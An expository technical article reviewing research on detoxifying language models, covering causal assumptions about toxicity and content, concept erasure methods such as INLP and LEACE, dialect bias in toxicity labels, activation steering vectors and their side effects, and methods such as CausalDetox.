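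Shu and colleagues have a rule for this case. The model has separate variables for tone, accusations and dialect, and it must reproduce both collections. Within a pair, only the tone and accusation variables can change in the first collection, and only the tone and dialect variables can change in the second. Changing the tone variable can't affect dialect, because dialect is fixed within each pair in the first collection, and it can't affect accusations, because they are fixed in the second. The tone variable is therefore restricted to tone, even though both collections contain pairs that differ in more than tone.

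In tests on pictures, the results agreed with this rule in five of six cases. The exception was traced to a training setting that had prevented the model from matching the data.

For detoxification, combining collections of rewrites may take less work than perfecting one. But applying the rule requires knowing which factors each collection leaves unchanged. If both the human rewriters and the language model tended to soften accusations, combining their rewrites would not restore the accusations, and a system trained on both could still remove them.

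## What must be known about how toxicity and content cause each other?

Most toxic comments have no polite version with the same content, so systems often learn from separate sets of toxic and clean texts, in which toxicity and content are correlated. How a system should handle that correlation depends on its cause, which researchers can rarely determine from the texts alone.

Suppose that a company has 100 rude and 100 polite complaints. Of the rude ones, 80 concern a broken computer, compared with 20 of the polite ones, so tone and fault have a correlation of 0.6. Three causal graphs could explain this:

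- Fault → tone. Content influences toxicity, because broken computers make their owners rude.
- Fault ← forum → tone. A third variable influences both. A forum for gamers may have rough manners and also attract people who push their computers until they break.
- Fault → archive ← tone. Selection creates the link. The company may have kept angry reports of broken computers for its lawyers and friendly messages about working ones for its advertisements.

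Annotation can create a similar link. If raters call a text toxic partly because of its content, content correlates with the label even if the content is unrelated to toxicity itself.

None of these graphs has an arrow from tone to fault, so rewriting all 200 complaints politely should leave 100 of them about broken computers. A system that made all 200 resemble the existing polite complaints would leave only 40 about broken computers.

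### Which independence to require

A common approach is to train a model with a penalty that makes its representation of content independent of toxicity. But Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that the right kind of independence depends on the causal graph.

Let f predict some fact y about the content of a text x. Write x(t) for the version of the text that would exist if its toxicity were t and all else were equal. The predictor is counterfactually invariant to toxicity if, apart from cases with probability zero,

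f(x(t)) = f(x(t′)) for all t and t′

This resembles restrictiveness, since a change of tone must not change what f reads in the text. Outside matched pairs, nobody observes both versions of a text, so Veitch and colleagues derived conditions that ordinary data can test. Applied to complaints, their Theorem 3.2 gives:

| How y arises | What links y and toxicity | What an invariant f satisfies |
|---|---|---|
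| It shapes the text: the computer is broken, so its owner writes | A common cause or selection | f(x) is independent of toxicity among texts with the same y |
| Readers infer it from the text: an agent marks the complaint as urgent | A common cause, without selection | f(x) is independent of toxicity overall |
| Readers infer it from the text | Selection, without a common cause | f(x) is independent of toxicity among texts with the same y |

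The last row also requires that the parts of the text affected by toxicity have no bearing on y.

Imposing the wrong condition would make a detector of broken computers less accurate on the company's complaints. A perfect detector reports a fault in 80% of the rude complaints and 20% of the polite ones. It satisfies the condition in the top row because it makes no errors in either group. But it fails overall independence, which requires the same rate of reported faults in both groups. Any detector that meets that requirement misclassifies at least 60 of the 200 complaints.

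These graphs don't include an arrow from content to toxicity. The condition in the top row still follows if the fault is the only content that makes people rude. If long phone waits also make people rude, the condition may penalise a predictor for using legitimate information about the wait. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, that their procedure discards too much when toxicity shares a cause with parts of the text that toxicity does not affect.

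They tested the theory by training BERT, a language model from 2018, on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. In one experiment they altered the words "the" and "a" in some reviews, for example by writing "thexxxxx", and made this marking correlate with the star rating. Reviewers write to explain their rating, so the top row applies. With the matching penalty, switching the marking changed 1.4% of predicted ratings. The best result with the overall penalty was 2.8%, with lower accuracy. In a test on unaltered reviews, where the model had to recognise clothing, the overall penalty made it more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives.

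A predictor can satisfy the right condition without being invariant, because the condition applies to groups of texts, while invariance must hold for each text. For example, the model that reversed the severity of toxic complaints satisfies overall independence but isn't invariant. Comparing complaints of equal severity would reveal this, but someone would first have to label the severity.

### The price of forced independence

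The cost of overall independence is easy to calculate when the factors vary by degrees. Let rudeness t and severity c each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.6. The best linear prediction of c from t is 0.6t. Subtracting it gives

c′ = c − 0.6t

Cov(c′, t) = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0

Var(c′) = 1 − 0.6² = 0.64

The new variable is uncorrelated with rudeness but has lost 36% of severity's variance. The share lost is the square of the correlation, so it would be 9% at a correlation of 0.3 and 64% at 0.8.

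Take two customers with equally serious faults (c = 1), one very rude (t = 2) and one of average manners (t = 0). Their values of c′ are −0.2 and 1, so a repair desk that sorted complaints by c′ would put the rude customer far behind the other. A system that knows the original rudeness could add 0.6t back and recover the severity. But if an operator sets the rudeness to 0 first, the system adds nothing back, and the rude customer's above-average fault comes out as slightly milder than average.

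Nonlinear methods cannot avoid the loss. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, proved that if two factors carry information about each other, forcing their learned versions to be independent makes at least one of them lose information about its own factor. They propose conditional independence instead. For a learned toxicity variable u and a learned content variable v, it requires

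I(u; v | t) = 0 and I(u; v | c) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The true factors always pass, however strongly they correlate. Once t is known, for example, t has nothing left to reveal about c. A toxicity variable that mixes in severity, such as u = t + c, fails because it still reveals severity among equally rude complaints.

Funke and colleagues compared three training targets on a problem with two correlated factors and noisy measurements. The table shows how much of the factors' variance each solution explained:

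| Training target | Correlation 0.8, as in training | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict both factors | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Predict both, with overall independence | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Predict both, with conditional independence | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The unconstrained solution used each factor to compensate for noise in the other, which stopped working when the correlation disappeared. Requiring overall independence gave poor results even on data like the training data. Requiring conditional independence lowered performance by one percentage point on such data and not at all when the correlation changed.

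Funke and colleagues found a similar pattern with photographs of faces, in a training set where most men smiled and most women did not. An ordinary classifier misclassified 49% of the unsmiling men, compared with 25% for one trained with conditional independence. To enforce conditional independence, they group examples that share a value of one attribute, shuffle the learned variables within each group, and train the encoder until a second network cannot distinguish shuffled examples from real ones. This requires labels for every attribute on at least some examples, which for comments would include labels for the content.

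### What a known graph makes possible

Knowing the causal graph can replace some of these labels. In *Disentangled Representation Learning in Non-Markovian Causal Systems*, Li, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) assume a known graph of the latent factors, including any hidden common causes, and prove which factors a system can separate by comparing data from several settings.

Suppose that the product influences how serious its faults are, and that serious faults make customers rude. The probability of each combination then splits into three terms:

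p(product, severity, rudeness) = p(product) · p(severity | product) · p(rudeness | severity)

If two forums differ only in their manners, their distributions differ only in the last term. Dividing one distribution by the other cancels the shared terms and leaves an expression that depends on severity and rudeness but not on the product. With an ordinary forum and two others whose manners differ enough, the learned versions of severity and rudeness cannot depend on the product.

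The learned product variable may still depend on rudeness, so changing the learned rudeness could also change the content, for example by turning a laptop into a phone. By the rules of Li, Pan and Bareinboim, a fourth collection would solve this if someone set the severity of the faults in it without regard to the product, for example by damaging computers at random. The learned product would then depend only on the product, and the learned severity only on severity, so an operator who holds both fixed while changing the learned rudeness will change only rudeness.

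The learned rudeness is then restricted to toxicity but may not be consistent with it, because it can still include some severity. Toxicity labels would fix that. The graph and the four collections therefore guarantee restrictiveness but not consistency, as pairs that share content do.

Without further assumptions, the comparisons can separate anything only if some mechanisms change and others stay the same. Toxic comments from a gaming forum and clean ones from a newspaper may well differ in topic, dialect and manners all at once. If so, comparing them would separate nothing.

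The theory also assumes an invertible generator, continuous factors, and knowledge of which mechanisms changed. Li, Pan and Bareinboim tested it only on simulated data, with graphs of three or four factors and 200,000 examples per setting. A graph of everything that detoxification should preserve would be much larger, and it could be wrong. For instance, if angry customers exaggerate, rudeness influences the reported severity, and the guarantee derived from the chain above no longer applies.

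### What concept erasure guarantees

Concept erasure requires neither a graph nor content labels. It edits a model's activations so that a chosen attribute, here toxicity, can no longer be predicted from them. One method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier with weights w to predict toxicity from an activation a, then removes the direction that the classifier uses:

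a ← a − (wᵀa / wᵀw) w

It repeats this with a new classifier each time, until toxicity is no longer predictable.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repetition with a single formula:

r(a) = a − W⁺PW(a − E[a])

The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that correlates with toxicity, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. After the edit, no linear classifier can predict toxicity better than a constant guess, which is equivalent to toxic and clean texts having the same average activation. Among all linear edits that achieve this, including those that add a constant, the formula's edit changes the activations least on average.

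The smallest edit can still remove content. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, rudeness t and severity c, with a correlation of 0.6. The formula turns (t, c) into (0, c − 0.6t), which is the same subtraction as before and removes the same 36% of the variance in severity.

Erasure can also leave toxicity behind. If rude complaints have an activation of −1 or 1 with equal probability and polite ones have 0, both groups have an average of 0. *LEACE* then changes nothing, although squaring the activation would separate rude complaints from polite ones. Its guarantee also holds exactly only for the data used to calculate the edit.

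*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that erasure conflicts with conditional independence when a task label and a sensitive attribute correlate. If no linear classifier can predict the attribute from the representation across all examples, and the representation still carries a linear signal about the task, then some linear signal about the attribute must remain among examples with the same task label.

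The company's complaints show why. Suppose that a linear score separates broken from working computers by one point, among rude and polite complaints alike. Without erasure, its average would be 0.8 for the rude complaints and 0.2 for the polite ones. Erasure requires equal averages, so the scores of rude complaints have to fall by 0.6 relative to the others:

| | Broken | Working |
|---|---|---|
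| Rude | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Polite | 1 | 0 |

Both averages are now 0.2, but you can tell the tone of any complaint about a broken computer from its score. A rude complaint about a broken computer also scores closer to a polite one about a working computer than to a polite one about a broken computer. The same conflict arises if erasure removes every trace of the attribute from the whole representation, including nonlinear traces.

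He and colleagues found the predicted leak in chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube. After erasure, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. An attack that ignored the diagnosis made the data look safe, because it did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone.

A proposed version of LEACE removes only the linear signal about the attribute within each task class. On the X-ray task, it recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost to ordinary erasure, while revealing little more about the tube within each diagnosis. These experiments used images, and the method needs both task and attribute labels. For detoxification, it would protect only the content that someone had labelled.

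### When the classifier itself uses content

Another weakness of INLP is that it depends on a trained classifier to find toxicity. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that such a classifier can use the task's coordinates even when the representation stores the concept and the task in separate coordinates, and the concept's own coordinates are enough to predict it with 100% accuracy.

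Common training methods favour a wide margin, meaning a large distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. Suppose the rude complaints nearest the boundary report more serious faults than the polite ones nearest it. A classifier can then widen the margin by giving some weight to severity, even though rudeness alone already classifies every complaint correctly.

INLP then removes a direction that includes content. If the classifier weights rudeness three times as heavily as severity, one step turns a complaint with rudeness 2 and severity 1 into one with rudeness −0.1 and severity 0.3. The same step turns a polite complaint with rudeness −2 and severity 1 into one with rudeness −0.5 and severity 1.5. The two faults are equally serious, but after the edit their recorded severity depends on how polite the customers were. Later steps cannot undo this mixing, and enough of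 them can erase the whole representation.

Kumar and colleagues then tested INLP on text, using task classifiers trained not to rely on the concept. Correct removal would have left their accuracy unchanged. On MultiNLI, the task was to detect contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of words such as "never". Accuracy fell to chance whenever task and concept were correlated. On two collections of tweets, it fell below 60%.

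Stopping INLP early is not a safe alternative. In a synthetic test where the task and concept labels agreed in 80% of the examples, by the time the classifier's accuracy began to drop, it depended more on the concept than it had before INLP started. Kumar and colleagues suggest that using pairs of texts that differ only in the concept is a more promising approach.

LEACE does not train a classifier, so it avoids the margin problem. But it removes whatever correlates with the label, including correlated content.

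### Labels that depend on dialect

So far, we have assumed that the toxicity labels are correct. But raters read the whole text before they decide, and its dialect can influence them. When it does, the causal graph is dialect → label ← toxicity.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that features of African American English correlated with ratings of toxicity in several widely used data sets. Classifiers trained on these data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect.

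An invented sample of 200 tweets shows what such labels do to a system that learns from them:

| | African American English | Other dialects |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 100 | 100 |
| Actually toxic | 10 | 10 |
| Labelled toxic | 20 | 10 |

Suppose raters label every toxic tweet as toxic, but also ten harmless ones written in African American English. A model that reproduces these labels perfectly has a variable that is consistent with the label but not with toxicity. A detoxification system that used this variable would rewrite the ten harmless tweets, and the easiest way to get them labelled non-toxic would be to change their dialect.

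The biased labels also affect the choice of penalty. One option is to require that verdicts be independent of dialect among tweets with the same label, but this would penalize even a perfect judge of toxicity. Of the tweets labelled toxic, such a judge would call only half of those in African American English toxic, but all of the rest. Requiring overall independence from dialect would not penalize the judge, who finds 10% of the tweets toxic in both groups. This agrees with the theorem of Veitch and colleagues, since readers infer the label from the text. Overall independence works only while toxicity is equally common in both groups, and a data set built by searching for particular words could easily break that condition.

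Removing dialect from the representation afterwards is unreliable. One of Kumar and colleagues' tweet datasets pairs each tweet's sentiment with its author's race. They trained a sentiment classifier against a second network trained to predict race, and found no significant reduction in how much the classifier relied on race.

Better labels would address the cause. When Sap and colleagues told raters that a tweet was probably in African American English, the raters were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Labels also depend on who the raters are. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues found in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022) that conservative raters, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

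## Does access to a model's activations settle the matter?

A language model already has a representation of text, so an engineer who wants to detoxify it does not have to learn one from scratch. Rudeness, topic and dialect help to predict the next word, so training tends to produce activations that encode them. Anyone with the model's weights can read and edit these activations.

Many concepts also seem to correspond to directions in activation space. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, state this linear representation hypothesis as an equation. If s lists the values of all concepts in a text, the activation is

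a = Ms

where each column of the matrix M is the direction of one concept. If this holds, it rules out nonlinear tricks such as reversing the severity of toxic complaints only. It does not rule out rotations, which are linear.

### What a difference of means contains

The usual way to compute a steering vector needs two groups of texts. The engineer runs the model on toxic and clean texts, averages each group's activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

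v = E[a | toxic] − E[a | clean]

Subtracting a multiple of v from the activations while the model writes should then make its output less toxic.

Under the linear hypothesis, v contains every concept on which the two averages differ. Among the company's complaints, 80% of the rude ones but only 20% of the polite ones concern a broken computer. If m₁ is the direction of rudeness and m₂ the direction of a broken computer, then

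v = m₁ + 0.6 m₂

Subtracting v from the activation of a rude complaint about a broken computer lowers the rudeness from 1 to 0, as intended, but it also lowers the recorded fault from 1 to 0.4.

If both groups had the same share of broken computers, the second term would disappear. This is an advantage over the earlier settings, because content has to match only on average, not within every pair. If some rewrites exaggerated a fault and others played it down, the errors would cancel out. But if 20% of the rewrites dropped an accusation and none added one, v would still contain 0.2 times the direction of accusations.

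Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much a topic mismatch harms steering. They computed steering vectors for ten concepts, once from a balanced set of examples and once from a set of the same size in which about 90% came from one group of topics. Each vector was the target concept's average minus the mean of all the concepts' averages. With the skewed examples, the vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so they pointed mostly at the topic. The score for concept, relevance and fluency, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.565 with the balanced examples and 0.306 with the skewed ones. Using topic labels to remove the topic direction raised the skewed score to 0.583.

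Xenos and colleagues also propose a filter that needs no topic labels. It keeps the part of v that lies in directions where the target concept's activations spread widely around the common centre but those of the other concepts do not. On the skewed examples, this gave a score of 0.543 and a cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the topic direction. The filter can remove a topic direction because the other concepts' examples also vary in topic. If an accusation occurred only in rude complaints, the filter would probably keep it as part of rudeness.

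Incidental features of the data can also end up in v. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) uses activations from multiple-choice questions and randomises which letter marks the desired answer, because v might otherwise encode the letter. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a vector meant to improve a model's judgement of whether one sentence follows from another. The model's failures were concentrated in one answer class, so the contrast between successes and failures mostly captured a preference for one answer. Replacing the difference of means with the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, did not help.

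Steering vectors that change the intended behaviour often have side effects on other behaviours too. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) computed difference-of-means vectors for 67 behaviours in three models and measured how steering one behaviour changed the others. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007. Some of these side effects are unavoidable, since a more concise answer usually explains less. A single pattern of elaborate versus terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variance.

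Better pairs do not seem to solve the problem completely. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, most of them trained on 72 pairs of answers for each of 500 concepts. Both answers in a pair responded to the same instruction, but only one expressed the concept. Stronger steering generally caused stronger side effects. On both models tested, any activation steering method that made the model express the concept more strongly than a prompt did also caused more side effects overall.

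### Do the outputs determine the vector?

Even if the two groups are perfectly balanced, other vectors might have the same effect as v, and then nobody could tell from the model's behaviour which of them is "the" toxicity direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

Their argument concerns logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next token. The Jacobian J is a matrix that records how strongly each logit responds to a small change in each coordinate of the activation. Adding v at strength α therefore changes the logits by approximately αJv. The null space of J consists of all vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, and for any such vector

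J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

If the null space contains anything besides zero, there are infinitely many steering vectors with the same effect, at least within this linear approximation.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They studied formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, but not toxicity. For each trait, they computed v from 50 pairs of prompts, added a random vector perpendicular to it, and had classifiers score the resulting texts for the trait. They measured the change with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, the mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen.

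They also compared each difference of means with a first principal component. The two sentiment vectors for Llama had a cosine similarity of −0.54, so they pointed in largely opposite directions, yet the sentiment of the resulting texts differed by only 0.19.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the null space of J contains more than zero, which need not be true when a matrix has more rows than columns. J has about 50,000 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and usually 2,000 to 8,000 columns, one for each coordinate of the activation. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this and appeal to the effective rank of J, which ignores directions with very small effects. But a direction with a small effect is not in the null space, and a large enough step along it would change the output.

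They also did not compute the rank of J. Instead, they recorded activations for 200 prompts and counted the directions in which the activations varied noticeably, finding 57 to 63 for Llama and 116 to 139 for Qwen. However, 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions, while Llama's activations have 4,096 coordinates and Qwen's have 2,048. The procedure would therefore count at least 90% of either space as unused even if every direction affected the output. The paper acknowledges that it does not verify the link between these measurements and the null space of J.

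Venkatesh and Kurapath's logit measurements, however, suggest that the perpendicular vectors they tested were not in the null space, since a vector in the null space would not move the logits at all. When they added a vector perpendicular to v and of the same length, Qwen's logits moved 85% to 105% as far as they had with v, depending on the trait, and Llama's moved 54% to 84% as far.

The paper emphasises a different comparison. The logits for v and for v plus a perpendicular vector were only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far apart as those for v and for an unrelated random vector of the same length. Geometry alone would make this ratio less than 1, because v is one vector length from v plus the perpendicular vector but about √2 lengths from the random vector. If all directions affected the logits equally, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, and Qwen's five ratios are between 0.67 and 0.73.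 Llama's ratios are lower mainly because v affected its logits more than a random vector did.

The trait scores probably barely changed because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to whatever direction controls politeness and should have little effect on it. Random directions had a tiny effect in the experiments of Ong and colleagues, which fits this explanation. Such a result shows that random vectors rarely steer a given trait, but they may still change the output in other ways.

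Some differences were not negligible either. In a test with 50 random vectors per trait, the average Cohen's d was 0.29 for sentiment in Qwen. When the researchers repeated the comparison on several kinds of prompt, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute these high values to noisier classifiers, but extra noise should usually lower Cohen's d, which divides by the standard deviation.

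The two opposed sentiment vectors look like stronger evidence. But the difference of 0.19 compares the two steered outputs with each other, not with unsteered text. If neither vector changed the sentiment much, the outputs would be similar whatever the directions. To see what the alternative requires, let v₁ be the difference of means, v₂ the principal component, and w a vector perpendicular to v₁, all of the same length. Then

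v₂ = −0.54 v₁ + 0.84 w

In the linear approximation, v₂ would have the same effect as v₁ only if w raised sentiment about 1.8 times as strongly as v₁. That is possible, but v₁ would then be a poor choice of sentiment vector. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the calculation could have returned −v₂ instead.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, offer better evidence that different vectors can steer the same behaviour. They computed vectors from seven types of prompt, and the vectors often differed in direction. On average, all seven types shifted behaviour as intended, and none was clearly best. For many individual inputs, however, the vectors had the opposite effect.

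*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) connects such failures to the training pairs. Across 36 data sets, steering worked better when the activation differences of individual pairs pointed the same way as their average. These differences may align poorly for toxicity if it includes swearing, contempt and threats, because removing each could require a different change.

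### Ambiguity that matters and ambiguity that does not

Suppose that an activation consists of three numbers: the rudeness of a complaint, the severity of its fault, and a number that the rest of the model ignores. Three steering vectors lower the rudeness by the same amount:

| Steering vector | Rudeness | Severity | Ignored number | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0 | 0 | Politer |
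| B | −2 | 0 | 5 | Politer, identical to A |
| C | −2 | −1 | 0 | Politer, with a milder fault |

Vectors A and B differ by an element of the null space, so they produce identical outputs. Someone who wants to know how the model represents rudeness cannot tell from its output which vector is right, but a repair desk that only needs to control the output can use either. Venkatesh and Kurapath set out to prove this kind of ambiguity, which is harmless for control.

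Vector C is the dangerous one, because a classifier that scores only politeness would rate it as highly as A. The perpendicular vectors in their experiments resembled C more than B in that they changed the logits considerably while the trait scores stayed about the same. The change may have been in harmless wording or in content, and trait scores can't distinguish the two.

The prompts could introduce content into v. In one formality pair, one prompt asks for a professional email about quarterly performance, and the other asks for a text message to a friend about how the quarter went. The difference between their activations can include the medium and the reader as well as the formality. This ambiguity comes from the data, so access to every activation does not remove it.

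### Pairs in which several concepts change

If nobody can supply pairs of texts that differ only in toxicity, pairs that differ in several unknown ways may be enough. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove this for a method they call sparse shift autoencoders. The sparse autoencoders used earlier for detoxification are trained to represent each activation with few features. A sparse shift autoencoder instead takes the difference between two texts' activations, which cancels out anything the texts share, and is trained to represent that difference with few changes.

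Write Δa for the difference between the activations of a pair and Δs for the corresponding changes in concepts. By the linear hypothesis, Δa = MΔs. A linear encoder r turns Δa into a list of estimated changes, and a linear decoder q rebuilds Δa from that list. Training minimises

E ‖Δa − q(r(Δa))‖² subject to E ‖r(Δa)‖₀ ≤ β

where ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that are not zero. The limit β is the average number of concepts that really change in a pair. In practice, the researchers replace the count with the sum of the absolute values.

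The guarantee needs four assumptions:

1. The linear representation hypothesis holds.
2. The directions of the concepts that change are linearly independent, so there are no more such concepts than activation coordinates.
3. The changes across all pairs are varied enough to span every combination of these concepts.
4. For each concept, the pairs in which it stays the same include changes in every other concept. In addition, the sizes of the changes vary continuously, without fixed relations between them.

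With the first three assumptions and no limit on the number of changes, the method recovers the concepts up to an invertible linear map L. This is not enough for steering, because the learned directions are the columns of ML, and each column can mix all the concepts. If L is the 45-degree rotation, the two learned directions are intensity and restraint, and lowering intensity by 2 lowers both rudeness and severity by 1.41. To undo L, one would need pairs for every concept in which only that concept changes, and the method was supposed to make such pairs unnecessary.

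The sparsity limit rules out mixed variables such as intensity and restraint. Suppose a third of the pairs change only rudeness, a third change only severity, and a third change both by varying amounts. Describing the pairs with the true variables takes an average of 4/3 changes per pair. Describing them with intensity and restraint exceeds the limit, because each depends on both rudeness and severity, so almost every pair takes two changes. With the fourth assumption, only the order and scale of the concepts remain undetermined. Each column of the decoder is then a steering vector for one concept, and an engineer can identify the concept by adding the vector and reading the output.

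Unlike a difference of means, this works even if concepts are correlated. But detoxification data fit the fourth assumption poorly. If a collection contains only toxic texts and their rewrites, toxicity changes in every pair, so no pair shows the other concepts changing while toxicity stays the same. The steering vector for toxicity could still be free of content if every other concept met the condition. But the learned measure of toxicity could also respond to accusations, so it would be restricted to toxicity without being consistent with it. Adding pairs of clean texts with different content could fix this.

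Yes-or-no concepts cause a more serious problem because their changes do not vary continuously. Suppose rewrites remove rudeness, an accusation, or both, and a false system records the change in rudeness as one variable and the change in accusation minus the change in rudeness as the other.

| What the rewrite removes | True changes (rudeness, accusation) | Changes in the false system |
|---|---|---|
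| Rudeness | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Accusation | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Both | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |

Both systems need four nonzero entries for the three rewrites, so they are equally sparse if the three kinds are equally common. If rewrites that remove both rudeness and accusations outnumber those that remove only rudeness, the false system is sparser. Lowering the false system's first variable while holding its second fixed removes the accusation along with the rudeness. If rudeness and accusations varied by degrees with no fixed ratio between them, the false system would need two entries for the last row and would be less sparse than the true one.

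The experiments did not include toxicity. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues measured how well the learned variables matched known concepts in activations from Gemma-2-2B, where 1 is a perfect match. They compared the method with four ordinary sparse autoencoders and with a linear classifier trained on labels:

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Classifier trained on labels |
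|---|---|---|---|
| Single words, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Flattering agreement with the user | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The advantage was large for correlated concepts in single words, a setting that resembles the theorem's conditions. It was smaller on longer texts, where labels worked better in all four cases. For refusal, which is probably the closest of these to toxicity, the improvement over an ordinary sparse autoencoder was smaller than the variation between runs.

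### Adding toxic text to the training data

So far we have treated the model's activations as fixed, but developers can also influence them by choosing the training data. Many developers filter out toxic text before training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that this makes toxicity harder to remove later, because a model that rarely sees toxic text may represent toxicity along directions that it also uses for other concepts.

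They first tested the idea on a tiny artificial model that had to store 12 features in four dimensions. They defined a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other feature's. When they gave the model more data about a rare feature, that feature's entanglement fell towards the average of the others, about 0.8.

Next, they trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with many toxic posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two models at each share. They then trained linear classifiers to recognise toxic statements from the activations of each attention head, a component inside a layer, but did not measure entanglement in these models. The classifiers' average accuracy was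 about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher with 25% of the data from 4chan than with none.

The effect on steering was much larger. The researchers steered 30 attention heads in each model at several strengths and scored the output with Perspective API from 0 to 100. The last column gives the model's prediction error on ordinary web text, where lower is better:

| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
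|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. But with weak steering it was less toxic on ToxiGen than the clean model was with strong steering, and its prediction error increased much less. The advantage was less consistent on RealToxicityPrompts, where medium steering of the 10% model and strong steering of the clean model gave similar toxicity and error. Strong steering of the 10% model produced the lowest toxicity but also the highest error.

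Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% 4chan data and rose beyond that, but stayed below the steered clean model's. Li, Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers. After this training, toxicity on ToxiGen fell from 38.86 with no 4chan data to 26.88 with 15%, then rose to 29.34 with 20%. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, the improvement was less than two points.

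These results suggest that training data can make toxicity easier to suppress, but they don't show that the direction used for steering is free of content. A classifier can detect toxicity accurately by using a mixture of hostility and mentions of the groups that hostility usually targets. The list of the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction had more toxic words for the model trained with 4chan than for the clean model, but it also included "Jew" and "Jews". "Gay" appeared on the clean model's list. Prediction error on web text would not show whether steering removes references to these groups, and Perspective scores could improve if it did.

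Even a direct measurement of low entanglement would not identify toxicity. If the directions of rudeness and severity are perpendicular and equally long, then so are the directions of intensity and restraint, so both pairs have an entanglement of 0. The measure was informative in the artificial model because the researchers already knew the true features.

The angle between two concepts' directions is also an uncertain guide to side effects. In the linear model, if the concepts' directions are linearly independent, adding the true direction of rudeness changes only rudeness, even if that direction is close to another. Angles matter more when a model stores more features than it has dimensions, as in the artificial experiment. In the three models that Ong and colleagues steered, the cosine similarity between steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects.

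## Do published detoxification methods meet the conditions?

Most detoxification methods use toxicity labels or pairs of texts, so the impossibility theorem for unlabelled text does not rule them out. But this supervision rarely guarantees that they preserve content, and researchers usually check only toxicity, fluency and general ability. CausalDetox (Wang et al., July 2026) makes the most explicit causal claims and needs the closest look.

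### How CausalDetox works

CausalDetox steers a small number of a language model's attention heads. The models that Wang and colleagues tested typically have 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads, and the researchers changed between 5 and 72 of them. For each head, they compute a steering vector v, the average difference between the head's activations on clean and toxic versions of the same texts. While the model writes, they change the activation z of every chosen head:

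z ← z + ασv

Here α is the strength of the steering and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along v.

The pairs come from ParaDetox and ParaTox. The vector v is a difference of means, so it also contains any content that the clean versions drop on average. The causal theory doesn't correct this, because CausalDetox uses it only to choose which heads to steer. CausalDetox picks heads by estimating how necessary and sufficient they are for toxicity, whereas an older method picks the heads from which a linear classifier, called a probe, best predicts toxicity.

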